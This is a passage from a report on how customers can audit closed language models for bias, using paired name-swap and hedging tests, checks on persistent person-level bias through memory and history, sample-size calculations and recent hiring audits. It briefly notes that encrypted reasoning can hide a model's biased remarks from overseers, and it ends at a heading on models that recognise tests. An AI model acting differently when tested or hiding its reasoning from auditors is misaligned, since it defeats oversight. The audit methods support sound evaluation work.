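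Much of the apparent discounting of uncertain wording may be a reaction to unfamiliar text of any kind. Inserting stray spaces into a message also moved patients towards home care, by 3.6 points, and putting everything in lower case did so by 5.2, though neither change makes a patient sound less sure. The researchers describe the results as general brittleness and do not claim that any one change pushes advice in a reliable direction. The employer can check for this by including a few meaningless edits in its paired tests. If deleting hedges changes scores no more than adding spaces does, the employer has found an unstable scorer and has little evidence of a penalty for hesitation.

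The follow-up, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Sense and Sensitivity*, added a comparison with ten physicians. Four kinds of rewording, including an uncertain tone, lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o and at least 13 points for two open models. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. These figures cover only cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewording. This restriction sensibly guards against rewordings that altered the medical facts, but it also guarantees that the physicians' accuracy appears stable. Across all cases, the physicians were also less accurate on messages with an altered tone, although those messages came from a different mix of cases. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that changes of style affected models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

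The two MIT studies also found different effects from rewording. In the 2025 study, it tended to reduce the care that models recommended, while in the 2026 study it made them more likely to recommend unnecessary care. Together, the studies are good evidence that these models react to wording that should not matter, but weak evidence that the models take hesitant patients less seriously.

The newest closed model in the interview, grading and medical studies is GPT-4o. No published test appears to compare how a closed model from 2026 scores hedged and plain interview answers. Kwon's experiment shows that the word "probably" strongly affects how some recent closed models assess a claim, but it does not show whether they give the speaker a lower score. Employers that use Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would have to run the comparison themselves.

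### Declining to assess a source

A model can also give someone's words no weight. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary distrust, using only the outputs of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their experiment is a guessing game with two urns, one mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model has to judge which urn the chips are coming from. It sees one chip itself, and then another participant reports the colour of a second chip, which the model cannot check. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model is not told this and has to state how reliable it thinks the participant is. If p is the share of red chips in the red urn and q the reliability, a report of red multiplies the odds on the red urn by

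[(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)].

When p is 0.7, a perfectly reliable report multiplies the odds by 2.33, and one that is 80% reliable multiplies them by 1.63. A report that is 50% reliable multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

The researchers varied only the description of the participant, for example "a Black male professor" or "a white male professor". They counted an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the source. Answers just above 0.5 were very rare, which suggests that declining is a separate choice and not the far end of a scale of distrust. The average reliability that a source receives is then

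(1 − π) × d + π × 0.5,

where π is the share of sessions in which the model declines and d is the average reliability it states in the others. Results for five of the ten model configurations show how differently the two parts can behave:

| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black / white source | Reliability when assessed, Black / white | Overall difference (Black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|
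| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

GPT-5.6 Luna ignored Black sources five times as often as white sources, but an auditor who dropped the declined sessions would conclude that it slightly favours Black sources. By contrast, Terra at low effort declined white sources more often, and Opus never declined anyone.

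Obvious instructions made the problem worse. Warning Luna, running at low effort, that the participant's reports were not always accurate raised its rate of declining from 34% to 72% for Black sources and from 13% to 37% for white ones. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline 63% to 93% of the time, depending on the group. But the difference between Black and white sources almost disappeared when the researchers scored the models' stated reliabilities over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true.

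The participant always spoke tentatively, adding each time that the colour might not tell them much. This hedging appeared as a reason for caution in some of the models' explanations, but the experiment cannot show how much difference it made because there was no plain version to compare. Researchers could easily test this by keeping the description fixed and varying the wording. Some initial caution about a hedged report would be reasonable, but if the reports were equally accurate in both wordings, a discount that persisted after many rounds of feedback would be much harder to defend.

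The employer can already apply the distinction between declining to assess an answer and distrusting it. A scoring model might set aside a hesitant answer as insufficient evidence and return a middling 3, which looks like a considered judgment in a table of averages. Asking the model to mark each answer as assessed or not assessed, and counting both, would reveal some of these cases.

### The size of the penalty and its cause

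Some evidence suggests that models encode cues to trustworthiness, so their activations might show what produces such a penalty. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, gave three small open models 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products, which readers had rated for trustworthiness. They trained probes to separate high-trust from low-trust accounts using the activations of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The best probe for each model was right 62% to 67% of the time. The writer's sense of certainty was among the related qualities that probes recovered best.

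These results are modest. With 280 test accounts, the best of a thousand useless probes could reach about 60% accuracy by chance if the two classes were the same size, and Llama 3.1 8B alone has 1,024 attention heads. The certainty measured was also how certain writers said they felt about their experience, which is different from how often they wrote "perhaps". Yeo and colleagues tested only whether the models encode such cues, not whether the cues affect a score.

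A customer can measure the penalty for hesitant speech with paired tests, given enough transcripts and some meaningless edits for comparison. But even full access to the model would not show how much of that penalty is unjustified, because that depends on facts about the speakers. The employer would need to know whether people who hedge in interviews do worse at the job, and it has performance records only for those it hired.

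The cause is harder to establish from outside. Llama 3.3 70B's written reasons suggest that it treated hedges as a sign of weak competence, but a model may also react to style alone or to an inference that the speaker is a woman. The last explanation is plausible because *The Medium is the Message* found that models' advice differed between patients they inferred to be male and female, even after the researchers removed explicit mentions of gender. Those differences could have other causes, though.

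If the penalty stays the same when both versions in a paired test state that the applicant is a man, inferred gender probably explains little of it. If the penalty shrinks when the transcript includes solid proof of skill, inferred competence becomes a more likely explanation. Neither result would be conclusive, because the causes can operate together.

An employer that only wants to remove the penalty may not need to know its cause. It could delete the hedges from every transcript before scoring, though this would also delete expressions of real doubt. An applicant who claims that the model marked her down for being a woman has a greater need to know the cause but is less likely to find out.

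## Persistent bias for or against a person

*Persistent person-level bias* is a bias for or against one person that carries over from one judgment to later, unrelated ones. Suppose the employer hires an applicant who got a low score from the interview model, and later uses the same model to review her training requests, expense claims and bid for promotion. If she gets a slightly worse result each time than a colleague would have with identical paperwork, the model is biased against her in this sense.

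A simple equation separates this fault from group bias and from a single bad judgment:

s(i, t) = q(i, t) + g(i) + b(i) + e(i, t).

Person i receives the score s(i, t) on task t, and the work deserves the score q(i, t). Group bias, g(i), is the shift shared by everyone in the person's group. The error e(i, t) affects only one judgment. Persistent person-level bias, b(i), affects the person's scores across tasks.

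The demographic parity gap can miss b(i). If the model is biased against some women and in favour of others, the women's average barely moves. A single decision can't reveal the bias either, because the employer sees only the sum of b and e. If the bias is −0.3 points and one-off errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, an auditor would need about 28 judgments of the same person for the estimated bias to be two standard errors from zero, even if the auditor knew what each piece of work deserved. Few employers make that many comparable judgments about one person.

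Some carry-over from an earlier judgment is reasonable. If an employee submitted a false receipt last month, her next expense claim deserves a closer look, but the receipt is no reason to score her request for a language course lower. An auditor therefore has to choose later tasks to which the earlier judgment is irrelevant, and people may disagree about which tasks those are.

### Where the bias can be stored

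Using a model does not change its weights, which stay the same until the provider trains or replaces the model. A model can therefore be biased against someone repeatedly only if its weights already contain the bias or later input carries it over.

The model's weights may contain a bias for or against people whose names occur often in the training text, such as politicians, athletes and executives. They probably contain little about an ordinary applicant as an individual, and her name mainly suggests a gender, an ethnicity or an age. But the model might treat an applicant who shares a name with a notorious fraudster worse wherever her name appears.

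Within one conversation, the model computes its activations from all the text so far, including its own earlier answers. The customer can read most of that text, but not the encrypted reasoning that Anthropic's interface carries over from earlier turns. If the model wrote in that reasoning, while scoring an applicant's first answer, that she seemed evasive, the remark could affect her later scores without the employer seeing it.

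Memory systems save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. They pick out the notes that look relevant to a new request and add them to the model's input. An employer that runs its own memory software can read these notes. If the provider runs the memory, access depends on the product. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT users could delete individual memories or switch the feature off.

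| Place | Can the customer read it? | Can the customer reset it? | How can the customer test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No, but it can hide the name or change models | Replace the name with an invented one that suggests the same gender and background |
| Activations in one conversation | No, only the visible text behind them | Yes, by starting a new conversation | Repeat the task in a new conversation |
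| Stored memory | Yes, if it runs the memory software | Yes, by editing or deleting notes | Repeat the task with the notes removed or replaced |

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

An employer might save money by scoring many answers in one conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026; short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments") tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation affect later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged 63 items in fresh conversations and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each condition ten times and collected about 84,000 responses.

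The probability of an answer shifted by an average of 11 percentage points after mostly "no" verdicts, 10 after an even mix and 5 after mostly "yes" verdicts. The overall effect size (the average shift divided by its standard deviation) was 0.17, which researchers usually call small. But the model's most frequent answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29% for code and 6% for meals. Chance probably explains only a small part of these changes, because a model's answers to the same item in fresh conversations agreed about 97% of the time.

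The effect was more than twice as large for items on which a model's answers already varied (0.36) as for items on which it always gave the same answer (0.15). An employer would see this most with borderline applicants. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than the average.

The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no", but its formula, applied to its results, implies a drift towards "yes". Its examples also imply this, since GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time in fresh conversations and approved them every time after mostly negative verdicts.

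An evenly mixed history of verdicts shifted answers nearly as much as a lopsided one, so having given earlier verdicts seems to matter more than what they were. When Temkit filled the history with trivia questions instead, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. In the same two small models, five lopsided verdicts among fifty had a similar effect whether they came at the start, came at the end or were spread throughout. The effect of early verdicts may therefore not fade as a conversation goes on.

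Temkit's models judged code, comments and meals, not people. If an employer scores one applicant after another in a single conversation, each applicant's score may depend on who came before, which is unfair but isn't a bias against a particular person. It becomes such a bias if the employer scores all of one applicant's answers together and her marks on the technical questions change her marks on the rest. As a remedy, Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for every item, which any customer can do, although it gives up the savings from reusing the same input.

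### Prejudice in long-term memory

A fresh conversation does not help if a memory system brings old text into it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, connected six models to three memory systems and simulated 100 exchanges with a user who asked academic questions. Another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions so that the user let slip a prejudice, for instance by complaining about an older colleague who could not cope with new software. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers paused the conversation and had the model make decisions about salaries, creditworthiness and other matters, in scenarios where only the person's group differed. They measured unfairness as the spread of the group averages,

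GBV = √[ (1/K) × Σ (s̄ₖ − s̄)² ],

where K is the number of groups, s̄ₖ is the average score of group k from 0 to 100, and s̄ is the average over all groups.

Ma and colleagues give exact figures for two models at the highest rate of prejudiced remarks. By the 80th exchange, the average spread had grown by anywhere from 0.23 points for Claude Haiku 3 with the memory system Letta to 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Mem0. For comparison, DeepSeek's averages for four racial groups already had a spread of 6.9 points before any conversation. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little even at the highest rate. The risk therefore depends heavily on the combination of model and memory system, and an employer would have to test the combination it uses.

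Prejudice about one characteristic also affected others. When the user's remarks concerned only one characteristic, such as income, the spread for other characteristics grew in 70% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Remarks about age were an exception and often reduced the other spreads.

These results concern groups, and few real users express a prejudice in 30% of their requests. But the results do show that text saved during one task can change decisions in an unrelated one. Kwon's experiment with the stored note about Alice is closer to a bias about one person, since whether models gave her access to a system depended on a single sentence. However, that note described her job and would have been relevant if true. A direct test would store an unfavourable remark about someone's character, then check whether it changes decisions to which character is irrelevant.

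A customer can reduce the problem without the provider's help. Ma and colleagues used a second model, with no memory of its own, to inspect the retrieved notes and label any prejudice in them. This cut the growth in spread by 43% to 55% when the second model was DeepSeek-V3.1, but a small Llama model was too weak to check the notes reliably.

### Inferences about the user

Besides drawing on earlier verdicts and stored remarks, a model might form a picture of someone from the way they write and apply it to everything they ask afterwards. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues claimed that a model builds an internal picture of its user. Using the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B on a conversation, their probes correctly identified the user's gender, age group, education level and socioeconomic status 94% to 98% of the time.

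In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) checked how well the same attributes could be predicted without a language model. A simple classifier that counted words and short sequences of letters did about as well as the probes. Both had an accuracy of 0.98 for age. The classifier scored 0.92 for gender against the probe's 0.94, 0.97 for education against 0.96, and 0.96 for socioeconomic status against 0.97. All four differences were within the classifier's margin of error.

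Garg expresses a probe's result as a share of the possible improvement over such a baseline:

U = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

For gender, the rounded figures give U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. The denominator is only 0.08, so a small error in either accuracy changes U a lot. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison.

Counting words worked so well because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played the users, each with an assigned age, gender or other attribute, and wrote text that gave the attribute away. A probe could therefore score highly by picking up the same words as the classifier. The published accuracies do not establish that the model forms a picture of its user, but they do not refute it either, since the model could form one from those words. Chen and colleagues also used a second set of probes to steer the model's answers, and comparing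 accuracies does not test whether steering works.

Real conversations are a harder test because people seldom state their age or education. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used conversations from people who had reported their own characteristics. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B generally beat simple guessing in some later layers, but not by much. On F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the best scored about 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups and about 40 when choosing among all groups. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics, only its guesses for gender and English proficiency beat always naming the most common group. One ordinary conversation apparently gives these models at best a rough idea of who the user is, though months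 of stored memory might give them a clearer one.

A customer can also ask a closed model to guess who wrote a question. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked who had probably written them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Because the prompt asked for a guess, the experiment cannot show whether the models would guess without being asked.

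### Topics as stand-ins for demographics

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether a conversation changes a model's answer to an unrelated question asked afterward. They took more than 34,000 conversations from two datasets and followed each with questions on salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics. Three open-weight models answered, and the researchers averaged the answers to 50 questions per topic for each conversation.

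The recommended salary varied by up to $20,000 depending on the conversation before the question. It varied far less between demographic groups. Where the differences were statistically significant, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. The conversation's topic was generally the best predictor of the advice. Llama 3.1 8B recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about budgeting or job hunting.

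Topics can stand in for demographics because groups talk about different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. This can happen without a model inferring anyone's age. But topics explain only part of the group differences, since adding them to the researchers' statistical model reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by a median of 14%.

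Topics also leave much of the variation between individuals unexplained. Gemma's average salary recommendations for two users from the same demographic group differed by $1,678 if they had discussed different topics and by $1,494 if they had discussed the same one. The topic categories in that comparison were broad, with 22 covering most of the conversations, so "travel" could include conversations about both cruises and hostels.

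Of these findings, the $20,000 range comes closest to measuring b(i), because each average covers 50 questions unrelated to the conversation. But the shift comes from a particular conversation, and the same person might get different advice after talking about something else. The shift would become a bias about the person if a memory system carried the fact that her budget is tight into later conversations.

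### OpenAI's study of users' names

A provider can study these effects on data that outsiders lack. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI examined whether ChatGPT treated users differently because of their names. ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of their chats, often because its memory had stored it. The researchers took 1.1 million prompts from paying users, generated replies as if the user had a typically male or female name, and had GPT-4o judge whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype. They subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the rate of stereotyped pairs, so that random differences would cancel out.

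On a random sample of prompts, the resulting rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from stored memory as when it came from a profile written by the user. An outside test that only puts a name in the prompt could therefore underestimate the rate in the product.

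The researchers also tested versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, which customers could not have done. Biases in those versions were 3 to 12 times larger. Outsiders cannot reproduce the results on the private prompts, but OpenAI published the instructions needed to imitate user profiles through its interface.

OpenAI used GPT-4o, one of its own models, to judge its models. On a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34). The study also looked only at the first message of each chat, so it could not detect bias that builds up over time. Because the researchers chose names to represent groups, the study measured group bias linked to a stored name, not bias against any one user. Eloundou and colleagues report that the work led OpenAI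 to add internal evaluations to track these biases.

### Swapping one person's history for another's

An employer can test for carry-over through an ordinary interface. It chooses one employee and, say, 20 tasks unrelated to anything in her stored history. It then runs each task with her history, with no history, and with the histories of ten colleagues, changing the names and job titles so that every history appears to be hers. The text of the tasks stays the same. For m tasks, the two comparisons are

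R = (1/m) × Σ [s(t, own history) − s(t, no history)]

W = (1/m) × Σ [s(t, own history) − average of s(t, colleague's history)].

Suppose she averages 3.4 with her own history, 3.9 with none and 3.5 with her colleagues' histories. R is −0.5 but W is only −0.1, so most of the drop comes from having any history at all, much as an evenly mixed history shifted verdicts in Temkit's experiment. If the differences that make up W have a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, its standard error is 0.4/√20, or about 0.09, so −0.1 could easily be noise. If she had also averaged 3.9 with her colleagues' histories, W would have been −0.5, and something particular to her history would almost certainly be lowering her scores.

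In any group of employees, someone's history will produce the lowest scores. The employer should therefore repeat the test on 20 new tasks and check whether the same people's histories produce the lowest scores again. With ten repeats of each combination, one set takes 2,400 requests per employee. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, this costs about $240 per employee if each request uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

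If the bias persists, the employer can look for its source by deleting notes one at a time or removing verdicts from the history while keeping the facts. It can also compare the employee only with colleagues whose histories cover similar topics. If her scores recover when the employer deletes a note that says she "was evasive about dates", the employer knows which text lowered them, but not why. The model may have treated her as dishonest, inferred something about her background or merely reacted to a negative word. The test also can't show whether the note was true or should have counted in the later tasks.

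A null result also does not show that the history has no effect, because the history might raise her scores on some tasks and lower them on others, or matter only for a kind of task the employer did not try. Running the tasks without any history leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any bias in them remains. If her scores are still low but rise under an invented name, her name is probably lowering them, either because the model associates it with a particular person or because of the group it suggests. The employer can try several other names from the same group to tell which, but each name has associations of its own. The employer cannot remove the association from the model, but it can hide her name.

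## What can be tested through the interface

Deleting an applicant's hedges and swapping one employee's history for another's are both paired tests. An employer with an ordinary account can run paired tests on almost anything it can change in a transcript. It can detect smaller differences by matching the inputs more closely and using more of them.

### Running a paired test

An employer testing whether its interview model scores women lower than men must first choose how to indicate an applicant's gender. The usual choice is a name, which is a weak cue on its own. *Before a Human Reads the Name* also used titles, pronouns and gendered descriptions in its résumés. Five mostly older models, each playing two recruiter roles, estimated a higher average salary for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%. The descriptions complicate this result because they included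 "people manager" for women and "technical lead" for men, which could be different jobs. When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate detectably in four of the eight combinations tested. An employer can avoid this ambiguity by changing one cue at a time.

Next, the employer makes the matched versions by replacing the name, title and pronouns throughout and removing details that could reveal the original gender, such as a degree from a women's college. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) prepared real job applications this way and then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended race or gender more than 90% of the time. Without such a check, a finding of no gap may only mean that the model missed the cue.

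Every transcript should appear equally often with each group's names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report that they failed to do this in one part of their own audit. They assigned names to applications on a repeating schedule, which happened to put Black names on weaker applications. Under one wording of the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the gap disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

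The employer then sends each version in a new conversation, in random order, so that a change to the model during the test would affect both versions alike. If the employer's real system compares several applicants in one request, the employer should rotate their positions in the list.

The estimate is D, the average difference between the two versions' scores. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, if the n pairs are independent. Ten answers from one applicant are not independent, so the employer should treat each applicant as one cluster. In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, correcting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large.

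Finally, the employer should check that its test can detect a known disparity. For example, a colleague could secretly lower the scores of the female versions by 0.2 points before the analysis, but this checks only the calculations. To check the inputs as well, the employer could instead tell the model to deduct points for female applicants and see whether the test detects the resulting disparity.

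### The number of transcripts

If the employer compared two separate groups of transcripts, it could use the standard formula

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference in average scores, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 15.68/0.04, or about 390 transcripts per group. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, reach almost the same number. For d = 0.05, the employer would need about 6,300 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the sample.

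Most of this effort goes into averaging out differences between applicants, and pairing removes those differences. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs is

n = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

| Design | To detect 0.2 standard deviations | To detect 0.05 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 390 per group | 6,300 per group |
| Pairs, correlation 0.5 | 200 pairs | 3,100 pairs |
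| Pairs, correlation 0.9 | 40 pairs | 630 pairs |

Scoring a long transcript with GPT-6 Astra costs about 20 cents, so scoring 630 pairs would cost about $250, and scoring two groups of 6,300 would cost about $2,500. Finding enough suitable transcripts may be harder than paying to score them.

Random variation between runs lowers the correlation. The employer can average out this variation by scoring each version several times, but new transcripts usually help more, so repeats make sense once it has no more transcripts to add. Suppose repeated scores of one transcript have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the true effect of the name varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With 1,000 requests, the employer could score 100 pairs five times each and estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.044 points, or score 500 pairs once each and reduce the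 standard error to 0.034 points.

Customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot lower the temperature to reduce this variation. Miller advises against doing so anyway, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting, because a lower temperature changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores vary more from question to question.

### Evidence from hiring audits

Gaebler and colleagues studied a situation similar to the employer's. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and recorded interview answers. They gave models each applicant's résumé and a transcript of the answers, and had the models rate the applicant from 1 to 5.

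The researchers began with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. US guidance treats a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign. If 30% of women and 38% of men get a second interview, the ratio is 0.79. But with 400 applicants in each group, the 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.96, a range that includes both serious and slight disparities. The Texas ratios were similarly imprecise, and the direction of the racial disparity depended on the cut-off score. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than white applicants did, but got at least a 4 less often.

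The results were clearer when the researchers compared paired versions of the same applications. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly white district. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* summarises the work, which grew to cover 11 models, and reports that the differences were often just a few percentage points. Its main advice is that an audit should match the use, since a model may behave differently with another task, prompt or group of people.

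The Texas study also shows that a name-swap test may cover little. Removing names and pronouns hardly changed the adverse impact ratios, and a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. A model whose outputs depended on those other signs but not on names would pass the test.

Auditors can measure much smaller gaps with larger samples. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each of which gave yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. Only the pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different decisions on 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.16 points.

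All the models released since 2024 showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, although only one of their models dates from 2023. An employer can therefore learn little about a new model from an audit of the one it replaces.

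### An audit of five models

Some disagreement between audits may come from the format of the questions. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help from people whose names suggested their race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white ones. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white ones and showed no clear effect for Black claimants. An auditor who used only one format could therefore have found either favouritism towards minorities or a penalty against some of them, depending on the format.

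Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). For each field, they paired each of 12 invented profiles with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups, half male and half female. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time, with ties allowed. Some rankings compared identical profiles under different names. In others, the profiles varied in quality to hide the comparison, and the researchers rotated names and positions so that no group got the better profiles more often.

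Before collecting data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The reversal did not appear either. These are the hiring results for Black applicants compared with white ones:

| Format | Difference (95% interval) | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
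|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.064 points |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to 0.2) | 0.5 percentage points |
| Ranking, original sample | +0.03 positions (−0.15 to 0.20) | 0.25 positions |
| Ranking, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.074 positions |

The original ranking sample was too small to exclude a penalty as large as the one Lukk found, so the researchers added 600 more rankings of four applicants. With the enlarged sample, they could exclude any hiring penalty larger than 0.052 positions. A penalty of that size would cost a Black applicant one place in about every 19 rankings on average. The researchers decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate, which weakens the result somewhat, but they disclosed this and fixed the size of penalty they wanted to exclude beforehand.

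The audit was also tested on triage rankings with known disparities planted in them. It estimated disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 at 0.19 and 0.48. It estimated disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 at 0.03 and 0.08, but could not distinguish either estimate from zero. The audit could therefore detect large disparities, but the case against a small hiring penalty depends on the enlarged sample.

The order in which applicants were listed affected the rankings about as much as any group difference. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, and the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. An employer that always listed applicants alphabetically could give the same people a small advantage every time.

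### Interpreting the null result

The audit is good evidence that these five models, taken together, give Black-sounding names at most a very small ranking penalty in this hiring task. It needed only the models' answers, so an outsider can put an upper limit on the size of a particular fault without looking inside a model.

The result does not exclude a small advantage for Black applicants in ratings. In lending, they received 0.045 points more, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.074. That difference has a p-value of about 0.0025, but a lone significant result among 36 comparisons would need one below about 0.0014. Gaebler et al. and Gao et al. found gaps in the same direction, which makes a small real advantage more plausible than the lack of significant results suggests.

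The bound for hiring also does not apply to the other fields. In lending and triage, the audit could reliably detect only ranking differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, which are larger than the penalty being tested. When the researchers reran Lukk's original requests on their five models, both effects were in the original directions, but their intervals included zero. The original reversal might therefore depend on the charity requests or on details of how Lukk asked the question.

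The employer's system reads interviews instead of the short invented profiles used in the audit, and it probably uses reasoning, which the researchers switched off for every model except Gemini. When they switched it on for two models, the hiring advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but that was a small exploratory test. They did not check whether the models recognised the race each name was meant to suggest. They also did not test hesitant speech or bias against a particular person, so the result cannot rule out problems with either.

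### Choosing the most informative queries

*Audit Me If You Can* presents BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), a method that reduces the number of requests by choosing them as the audit proceeds. It estimates how much a model's AUC differs between two groups. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example, such as a qualified applicant, above a random negative one. The auditor needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct answers.

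BAFA first sends a small batch of texts to the closed model. It then trains two small language models on the auditor's computer to reproduce the scores received so far. One learns to produce the largest gap between groups that those scores allow, and the other the smallest. The difference between the two gaps measures the remaining uncertainty. BAFA then sends the closed model the texts on which the two small models disagree most, retrains the small models with the new scores, and repeats until the difference is small enough.

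On a hate-speech classifier deliberately made unfair, BAFA reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, while stratified sampling, which draws texts at random within each category, needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1 mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for stratified sampling. With a looser target of 0.05, BAFA needed 148 and stratified sampling 212.

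The savings are therefore largest when the auditor wants a precise answer. Even the stricter target was loose for GPT-4.1 mini, because the model's actual gaps were about 0.02 to 0.045. BAFA's range also contained the true gap less reliably for that model than for the hate-speech classifier, so the researchers advise using such ranges as a guide without assuming they contain the true gap.

An employer would save about $280 by making 1,408 fewer requests at 20 cents each, but training the small models repeatedly could use up some of the savings. The employer would also need to know which applicants were actually qualified, including those it rejected. BAFA seems more useful to an outside auditor who has a labelled dataset and a strict limit on requests.

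### Untested inputs

An audit covers only the inputs and outputs that someone chose to test. Suppose the employer swaps names in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and no score moves by more than a point. The true rate of larger changes could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among 20,000 applicants, that would be 60 people. The calculation also assumes that future transcripts resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover a job the employer has never advertised before or speakers whose accents its software transcribes poorly.

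Testing only one type of output can also miss bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* found a consistent gender gap in salary estimates but only a small one in the jobs that models recommended. An auditor who had checked only the job lists could have missed most of the problem. A name-swap test would not reveal the penalty for hedging that appeared in simulated interviews.

### Models that recognise tests

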